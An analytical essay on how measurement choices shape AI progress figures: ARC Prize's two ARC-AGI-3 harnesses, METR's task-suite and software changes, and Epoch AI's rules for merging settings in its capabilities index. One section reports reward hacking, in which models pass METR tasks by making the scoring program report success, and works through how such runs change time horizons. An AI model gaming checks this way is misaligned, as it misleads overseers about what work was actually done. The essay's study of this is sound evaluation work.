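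The revised scores put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%. The revision raised the March record by a third and moved it from Google to Anthropic without a new model. Opus 4.6's score doubled while Gemini's rose by less than a tenth, so no single conversion factor links the old scores to the new ones. All these scores are tiny. A model could get 0.50% by completing the first level of about four games as efficiently as the baseline player and completing nothing else.

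### What the two harnesses do with the model's context

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses that handle the *context* differently. The context is the text a model receives as input when it chooses its next action.

In the Standard harness, the model receives the current state of the game as text, with each cell of a 64-by-64 grid written out. It reasons privately, then writes a reply that contains an action and any notes for later turns. The harness carries out the action, saves the reply and discards the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model receives its past replies but not the reasoning behind them, so any plan it did not write down is lost.

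The harness also deletes the oldest messages once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation can hold at most 42 grids. Games can last much longer than that. ARC Prize quotes notes that Astra wrote at frame 219 of one game and frame 708 of another.

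The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built for managing context. For Astra, OpenAI's servers keep the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and the model continues from there. When the conversation gets too long, a step called *compaction* replaces it with a summary, which can include earlier discoveries.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores on the semi-private set and the total cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest $100.

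| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

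The well-known pair of figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes from two different effort settings. At max effort the harness makes a difference of 36 points, at high effort 45, and at low effort more than 80. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences among the adapter scores may be chance. (Picking the best score across settings raises a problem of its own, which returns with the Epoch Capabilities Index.)

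In the Standard runs, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which supports OpenAI's account of what goes wrong there. A likely explanation is that a model without private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort some of the reasoning is private and is lost after every move. ARC Prize does not offer this explanation, and it remains a guess because each score comes from a single run.

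### The case for each harness

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. The interface provides the information needed to solve each game, and the model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

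This reflects a worry about human help. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such a harness mainly reflects the ingenuity of the people who built it. As an extreme case, ARC Prize published a harness that uses no model and scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

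That objection does not apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for these games. Chollet, as quoted by the technology vendor Noqta, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all API users, which he distinguishes from harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had also predicted that the best general ideas would move from harnesses built by outsiders into the developers' own services. It gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1.

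OpenAI argues that a common harness can hold a model back. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available and serves them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The Standard harness therefore tests them under conditions they were not trained for and few users would choose. In July 2026 OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on the public games. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, where it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra then found an effect in the same direction. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

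The human baseline strengthens OpenAI's argument. ARC Prize says it tries to put people and machines through the same procedure, but the people in its testing centre did not forget their reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter is therefore arguably the fairer condition for comparing a model with a person. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, but it used the adapter in those runs, so the claim of human parity applies to the model together with OpenAI's context management.

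The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Any customer can use these features with OpenAI's models, but another company's model would need that company's own adapter. A comparison between the two models would then measure the adapters as well.

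The adapter scores are also so close to 100% that they barely distinguish strong models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. Strands has an interest in promoting its harness, and its runs probably used the public games, since ARC Prize does not release the semi-private ones. If the claim is correct, Opus 5 and Astra score about the same in a good harness but differ by more than 30 points in the Standard one.

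For a buyer, the adapter result is still the relevant one, and it also cost less to produce. ARC Prize publishes both results with separate labels, and its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, still provided for this in November 2026. According to the policy, the harnesses are used to answer different questions. METR faces the same choice, because its time horizons also depend on its evaluation software.

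### How much of the rise since March came from the harness

In March, ARC Prize said its official leaderboard used no harness. By this it meant that every model got the same short prompt, which said that the model's entire reply would be carried to the next turn. This matches the later description of the Standard harness, so the March scores and Astra's 62.7% appear to come from the same kind of test, though the software may have changed slightly in between.

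| What the comparison uses | March 2026 | September 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness at both dates | 0.50% | 62.7% | 62.2 |
| Standard harness, then Provider Adapter | 0.50% | 99.9% | 99.4 |
| March score before rescoring, then Standard harness | 0.37% | 62.7% | 62.3 |
| Provider Adapter at both dates | Not measured | 99.9% | Unknown |

Switching harnesses accounts for 37 of the 99 points in the second row, including the small effect of the different effort setting. The rescoring barely changes the rise in points but greatly changes the multiple, since 62.7% is 125 times 0.50% but 169 times 0.37%. With a starting value so close to zero, the multiple depends more on the baseline than on the models.

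TNW published the mixed comparison, setting Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and later explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the like-for-like gain was 55 points, compared with 92 in the mixed comparison.

Linking the two series would require testing several models in both harnesses. Astra's best scores give a ratio of 1.6 between the harnesses, but it could not have been much higher because scores are capped at 100%. Sol's ratio was 2.9 on the public games. Neither ratio can be used to fill in the missing entry in the table. If Opus 4.6 was too weak to work out the games, access to its earlier reasoning would have added little, and the rise under the adapter would be close to 99 points. If it was losing useful discoveries, that rise would be smaller.

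Anyone maintaining such a chart must also decide whether to include Astra. ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* state that it shows only systems that cost less than that to run. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332. If applied strictly, the rule that excluded o3-preview's 87.5% would also exclude every Astra score, and the line would stop at an earlier model.

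Models improved greatly on this test within six months, since their scores rose 62 points without a change of harness. Whether they have reached the top of the scale or match people depends on the harness.

### Names that hide what answered

ARC Prize at least labels its two conditions. Many product names do not show which components produced an answer. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. If the router sends a share $p$ of test questions to the reasoning model, regardless of difficulty, the product scores

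$$p\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

where $r$ is the reasoning model's score and $f$ the fast model's. With $r$ at 80% and $f$ at 50%, raising $p$ from 20% to 60% lifts the product's score from 56% to 68%, although neither model has changed. A good router would do better than this by sending the hard questions to the stronger model. A tester who calls the reasoning model directly gets 80%, which is the right number for that set of weights and too high for the product that most people use.

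Some leaderboard entries are labelled "with fallback", including the one for Claude Opus 5.5 from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. This means that another model takes over when the named one does not answer, for example because a safety filter has stopped it. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right when it answers, and a filter blocks 10% of the questions. If blocked questions count as wrong, as the released o3's missing answers did, the score is 54%. If a fallback model answers the blocked questions and gets half of them right, the score is 59%. The higher score describes the service better, but five of its percentage points come from the fallback model.

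Anthropic has given one model two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, because the safeguards around it differ. They count as one model if models are identified by their weights, but as two if they are identified by name or by the whole system. On puzzles such as ARC-AGI, which should rarely set off a safety filter, the two should score about the same, so a chart that counted both would record one advance twice. On a test of cyberattacks, the safeguards could determine most of the score. The separate names are useful there, provided the chart keeps to one of them, because a switch from the more restricted version to the less restricted one would look like a gain in capability when only the safeguards had changed.

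## METR's time horizons: a new task suite and models that can no longer be run

ARC Prize could test GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses because OpenAI was still serving it. But METR can no longer run some of the models on its chart of time horizons, which goes back to GPT-2, from 2019. That became a problem in January 2026, when METR replaced the tasks behind the chart and the software that runs them. METR corrected an error in its statistics in March and published results on further tasks in November.

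### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR has a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score as passed or failed. It pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as that task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. For tasks without a usable human time, someone estimates the length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to new employees or freelancers, because they don't know the project beforehand. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

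METR then puts a model in a harness and has it attempt each task several times, usually six or eight. It fits a logistic curve to the results, which METR describes in a note of March 2026 and which can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model succeeds and $t$ is the length of the task. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model. At $t = h$ the probability is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A model with $h$ at 60 minutes and $\beta$ at 1 succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the horizon would still be 60 minutes, but the success rate would already be down to 80% on tasks of about four minutes.

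A model with a two-hour horizon may have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depends on which tasks of that length are in the suite.

### The change from TH1 to TH1.1

METR calls its original set-up of March 2025 TH1 and the January 2026 version TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the task, the human time assigned to it, or both. That left 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on.

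METR also needed harder tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. The new suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest.

At the same time, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

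METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had one under TH1. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Others were so far behind the best models at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend.

METR ran o1-preview and GPT-4-32k-0314, a variant of the March 2023 GPT-4 that accepts longer inputs, on the new tasks before the provider withdrew them, but it ran them in Vivaria. The oldest model with a TH1.1 value was therefore tested with the new tasks and the old software.

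The table gives the horizons METR published in January for seven models measured both ways.

| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | New value divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

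METR keeps models with a shared name apart. It lists two GPT-4 snapshots, from March and November 2023, and labels the two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet "Old" and "New". On TH1, the November GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March one. On TH1.1 the two are practically equal, so whether GPT-4 improved during 2023 depends on the suite. (The uncertainty intervals of the two snapshots overlap widely on both suites.)

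The trend became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. The doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR describes the first change as progress being 20% more rapid, which is roughly the reduction in the doubling time. For that trend, the number of doublings per year rose by 26%, and annual growth went from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9.

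METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It accepts that this slightly changes what it is estimating but considers the new suite better overall. The 131-day estimate lies within TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the interval shows how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks.

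Some readers took the update as confirmation that AI progress had sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew this conclusion by comparing the old doubling time of seven months with the trend since 2024. Measured in doublings per year, about two thirds of the increase comes from the later starting date and about one third from the new set-up. On TH1 alone, the doubling time was 196 days (1.9 doublings per year) for 2019 to 2025 and 109 days (3.4 per year) since 2024. Moving to TH1.1 reduced the 109 days to 89 (4.1 per year).

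### One pair of models, three doubling times

A calculation with only two models shows what happens when a chart mixes the suites. OpenAI released GPT-4 0314 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 877 days later. The doubling time between them is

$$\frac{877}{\log_2(h_{\text{GPT-5}}/h_{\text{GPT-4}})}$$

| Values used | GPT-4 0314, minutes | GPT-5, minutes | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
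| Both from TH1 | 5.4 | 138 | 188 |
| Both from TH1.1 | 3.5 | 214 | 148 |
| GPT-4 from TH1, GPT-5 from TH1.1 | 5.4 | 214 | 165 |

If METR had not run GPT-4 on the new suite while the model was still available, the last row would be the only way to include the new GPT-5 value in the comparison. The result doesn't describe growth on either suite, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise.

Linking the two series through an overlap doesn't solve the problem either. If GPT-5 were the only model measured on both suites, its ratio of 1.55 would convert GPT-4's 5.4 minutes to 8.4, but METR's actual result was 3.5. The doubling time would still be 188 days, because multiplying the whole old series by one number doesn't change its growth rate.

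A conversion that changes with the length of the horizon might do better. The curve $h_{\text{new}} = 0.41\,h_{\text{old}}^{1.27}$ passes through the values for GPT-4 0314 and GPT-5. It predicts about 547 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR put at 320, and 6.2 minutes for GPT-4 1106, which METR put at 3.6. Both predictions are within METR's uncertainty intervals, so the data don't rule the curve out. But someone who used it to estimate horizons for the missing models could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.7.

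METR did not convert the TH1 values for the three models from before 2023, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It combined them with the TH1.1 values for later models and obtained a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well. This in effect treats the ratio for the early models as 1, although the ratios for the next oldest models in the table are 0.65 and 0.42.

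This assumption probably matters little for the long trend. About 2,475 days separate GPT-2 from Claude Opus 4.5, which is 12.6 doublings at 196 days each. If the new suite had halved the early horizons, the trend would contain roughly one more doubling, and the doubling time would be about 182 days. The same error would matter more over a shorter period. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are only about six doublings apart on the new suite, so one more or less would change the doubling time by about 20 to 30 days.

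### Separating the software from the tasks

METR ran three models on both task suites in both Vivaria and Inspect, so readers can compare results when only the suite or only the evaluation software changes. The horizons are in minutes, and METR rounded those for the new suite to whole numbers.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
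| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR attributes a relatively small share of the overall change to the software. This is clearly right for the new tasks, since no model's horizon differs by more than three minutes between Vivaria and Inspect. It is less clear for the old tasks, where GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third in the move to Inspect and o3's fell by a sixth. METR compared the scores task by task and found that both models had done significantly better in Vivaria.

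o3's time horizon rose from 94 to 119 minutes, but how much of that rise is due to the new tasks depends on whether the tasks or the software is changed first. Changing the tasks first raises the horizon by 23%, and changing the software then adds 3%. Changing the software first lowers the horizon by 17%, and changing the tasks then raises it by 53%. The software change had different effects on the two task suites, so no single percentage describes its effect.

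METR ran two more models in both systems, using only the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect. On these tasks, the doubling time between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 is about 113 days in Vivaria and 102 in Inspect. The change of software may have contributed a little to the steeper trend, but the interval for Opus 4.5 in Inspect runs from under two hours to 21 hours, so the difference could easily be noise.

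The two-point example has the same weakness, because METR tested GPT-4 in Vivaria. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon on the new tasks from 6 minutes to 5. If the switch had lowered GPT-4's horizon by the same proportion, that horizon would be 2.9 minutes, and the doubling time from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be 142 days instead of 148.

### The statistical correction of March 2026

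Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on $\beta^2$ that made every curve a little too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to shorten it for weak ones. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

The January doubling times of 131 and 89 days predate the correction and are probably somewhat too short. If the full 20% reduction applied to GPT-5, its horizon would drop from 214 minutes to 171, and the doubling time between GPT-4 0314 and GPT-5 would rise from 148 days to 156.

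METR could make this correction for every model, including those it can no longer run, because it still had their scores. Any group that keeps complete records can correct its statistics later, but changing a task requires running the models again, which is only possible for those still available.

The strongest models are the most sensitive to such choices because so few tasks are too hard for them. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 12 hours, using a suite with no task longer than 30 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length.

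Excluding the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, cut the estimate by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's interval for the model as 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be a statistical artifact. METR now warns on its site that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

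### What to do with a run in which the model cheated

A model can also pass a task without doing it, for instance by making the scoring program report success. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR looks for it by hand and with keyword searches and language models. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

The decision can change the horizon a great deal. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, of which four are honest successes, three are honest failures and three are cheats. With $\beta$ at 1 and a curve that passes exactly through the resulting success rate, the three possible treatments give these horizons:

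| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 5.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 10.7 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 18.7 hours |

The highest figure is 3.5 times the lowest. A trend that doubles every four months would take about seven months to rise that much. A real fit would also use all the other tasks, so a few cheats would usually change the estimate less than this. Near the top of the suite, though, there are few other tasks to constrain the curve.

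Counting cheats as successes measures how often the scoring program accepts a run, which is not what the chart is meant to show. Counting them as failures suits someone who wants to know how much usable work the model delivers, but it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving the runs out avoids that problem only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, dropping those runs removes failures and makes the horizon too long.

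How cheating is treated doesn't affect the trend line if old and new models cheat equally often, but it changes the slope if newer models are better at finding shortcuts. TH1.1 also removed or repaired some tasks that were easy to cheat on, so a model could lose successes it had in TH1 without having become weaker.

### The update of November 2026

METR published its next suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tests public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from inside one company, which redacted much of it. TH2 adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated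 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

The most widely circulated figures are a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes them from The Information, so they are second-hand and approximate.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than METR's original seven months and the 131 days for models since 2023. But it is longer than the 89 days that METR reported in January for models since 2024, and almost the same as the 109 days on TH1. Whether it means faster or slower growth than METR had previously found therefore depends on the period it covers and on how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

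The latest points are too uncertain to show the recent pace. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on TH1.1 in February, and Astra has about 40 on the new suite in September, which would be a doubling every four months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66, so the horizon could have grown eightfold in those seven months or not at all. Only models measured on both suites can reduce this uncertainty, and models in the middle of the capability range are the most useful because they can do some of the old tasks and some of the new ones.

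Retired models are a smaller obstacle when a new suite only adds long tasks. By the logistic formula with $\beta$ at 1, a model with a four-minute horizon has less than a 0.2% chance of completing a 40-hour task. METR could predict that result without running the model, and so could keep GPT-4's old value. This did not apply in January, when METR also changed tasks within GPT-4's range. Open-ended tasks are harder to handle this way, because their length alone is a poor guide to how a weak model would do.

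Two of the new tests involve judgment, and models did badly on both. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If tests like these counted towards one overall horizon, METR could make the trend flatter or steeper by changing their share of the suite. Reporting them separately avoids this problem but leaves no single number that covers both judgment tasks and other tasks.

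All the horizons depend on how long each task takes people, which METR treats as known exactly. Nine days after the update, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for uncertainty in these times and for people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

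We would expect that pattern if the errors are similar for short and long tasks. An error that makes every horizon 2.3 times too long cancels out when one horizon is divided by another, but an error that grows with task length does not. ErnestScribbler could not test one such case, in which the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled. Their times would then be too short for the hard tasks, and METR would be underestimating both the recent horizons and the growth. The analysis suggests that the trend holds despite errors in timing, but it does not show that another set of tasks would give the same trend, and the change to TH1.1 is evidence that it might not.

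### Test harnesses, products and real work

One can object that METR's chart describes systems that few people use, since most people use these models in a product such as Claude Code or Codex. METR partly addresses this by including both products among the harnesses it considers, along with more general software. It chooses a suitable harness by trying each model on a small development set of tasks, and adjusts the set-up if the model is failing for reasons unrelated to its ability. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks to get the result.

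METR wants to find out what a model can do, and an everyday product may limit the model to reduce cost or add convenience. METR also gives its human testers much the same instructions and tools as the models, and a product's extra features could make those conditions less alike. Most of its tasks are private, and for open models METR uses only providers that don't retain data. These are good reasons to run a controlled test, but the result doesn't measure how the product performs.

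Because METR chooses a suitable harness for each model, the line on its chart may also include progress in harnesses. A recent model may benefit from a harness that its developer refined over months, and nobody did that work for the GPT-4 of March 2023. ARC Prize's Standard harness, by contrast, gives every model the same interface.

METR's tasks differ from everyday work even more than its harness does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares time horizons at 80% success. He finds that estimates that use the ECI to extend METR's trend are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents can handle inside the company, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents can handle. These ratios depend on that extrapolation and on his own adjustment of OpenAI's data. He argues that real work is messier than a benchmark. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work,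 and that the human completion times it uses are probably too long for people who know the project.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) confirms the gap in level. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A model with a horizon of a work week on METR's tasks should complete far more of them.

The two may be closer on the rate of growth. In March, OpenAI's agents had an estimated success rate of only 23% on tasks of two to four hours. Their estimated rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% by October. If METR's formula with $\beta$ at 1 applied to this work, these gains would imply that the horizon doubled every 3.8 to 4.6 months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success from June to October, so the agreement depends on the success rate, the months and the assumed shape of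 the curve.

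## The Epoch Capabilities Index: which test settings count as one model

METR tests each model in one harness and publishes one horizon for it. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses results from many testers, who may have run the same model at several levels of reasoning effort and through several providers. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, and their results yield scores for 264 models. Before calculating any score, Epoch AI has to decide which results belong to the same model. In autumn 2025 it gave GPT-5 separate scores at medium and high effort, but it now gives GPT-5 a single score.

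### How models that took different tests get onto one scale

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model's ECI must increase by about 35 points for WeirdML and about 13 for ARC-AGI.

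METR's curve has the same shape, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the models' scores, without using release dates or training compute.

This works because some models have taken several of the tests. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1. The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. The third model scored 90% on the easy test, so its capability is 22 points higher than the old model's. It scored 20% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 14 points above the third model's capability. The new model scored 60% on the hard test, so its capability is 4 points above that test's difficulty. The new model is therefore 22 + 14 + 4 = 40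 points ahead of the old one, although they never took the same test.

Such a link is weak when it relies on a score near the top or bottom of a test. If the third model had scored 95% on the easy test instead of 90%, the gap would be 47 points. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It also fits all models and benchmarks at once, so the link doesn't have to depend on a single model.

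*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which estimated values by minimising the squared errors. Epoch AI replaced it with a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's staff page for Alexander Barry, who leads work on the index. The new model produces a range of plausible values for each capability, and Epoch AI publishes their mean with a 90% interval.

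### One name, one release day, one score

Epoch AI assigns results to one model if they share a name and a release day. For each benchmark, it takes the model's highest score across all settings, including reasoning effort and the provider that ran the model. It uses the highest score to capture the upper end of what each model can do.

The index uses release dates to distinguish snapshots that share a name. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 and the June 2023 version scores 121.9. Their 90% intervals overlap, so the scores are only weak evidence for complaints that summer that GPT-4 had become worse. The two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also about four points apart, at 130.0 and 134.3.

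Models with different names are always separate, even if they came out together. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which score 158.7 and 161.7, on 23 April 2026. If OpenAI had sold Pro as an effort setting of GPT-5.5, the table would contain one model instead of two. The frontier line would hardly change, because it uses the higher score, but a chart without the Pro models would be three points lower on that date.

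The rule is fairly recent. An edition of Epoch AI's data from autumn 2025, whose newest model dates from 29 September, has four entries for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one for each setting. Ho and colleagues also listed settings separately. Their paper mentions GPT-5.1, so it dates from about mid-November 2025 at the earliest. By September 2026 each model had one score. An undated news item by Mordi describes the switch and refers to charts that run into 2026, which suggests that Epoch AI switched early that year.

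Mordi says the rule changed because models with many tested settings had been counted several times. The new rule fixes this, but the resulting score may not belong to any setting a customer can choose. The autumn edition contains two examples, with results from a mock mathematics competition and from FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems.

| Model and setting | Mock competition | FrontierMath, first version |
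|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, medium effort | 45% | 2% |
| o1-mini, high effort | 47% | 1% |
| o1-mini, best of each | 47% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 16,000 tokens of thinking | 47% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 58% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, best of each | 58% | 4% |

The differences on FrontierMath are small enough to be due to chance. Where a setting really suits one kind of task better, a customer who knows this can get close to the combined score by switching settings, but someone who builds a product on one fixed setting can't.

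### The best of several noisy results

Taking the highest score also raises the result when all settings are equally good. Suppose a model's true score is 50% at every setting, and each result has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of two results will be 2.8 points too high, the best of four 5.1 points, and the best of six 6.3 points.

The extra 5.1 points are worth one ECI point on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and 2.6 ECI points on one with a slope of 0.08. If all of a model's benchmarks had the same bias, the model would gain the equivalent of four to ten weeks of progress at the recent pace.

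Repeated runs reduce the bias. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Averaging 16 independent runs cuts a standard deviation of 5 points to 1.25, which reduces the advantage from taking the best of four settings to 1.3 points. Other testers often run a model only once. ARC Prize ran Astra once at each effort setting on ARC-AGI-3. The ECI includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3.

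This bias can change the slope of a trend line, because GPT-4 had no effort setting and recent models have several. Comparing the two editions gives a rough estimate of its size. Excluding GPT-5, twelve models that scored above 138 in autumn 2025 had results at more than one setting. Their September 2026 scores are on average 2.4 points higher than their best scores in the earlier edition. Eight models in the same range had only one entry, and their scores rose by 1.7 points on average. The 0.7-point difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are small and the benchmarks also changed between editions.

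The rule also favours whichever model had the best harness. Ho and colleagues note that outside testers generally don't use the same harness for every model on a benchmark, and Epoch AI lists like-for-like evaluation as work still to do. The set-up can matter even on a simple question-and-answer test. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI believes different settings explain the gap.

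The ECI uses Epoch AI's own results for GPQA Diamond but relies on developers' reports for 14 other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this problem because they include low scores as well as high ones.

### What 130 and 150 stand for

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would therefore not change any expected score, and neither would doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 at high effort scored 2.65.

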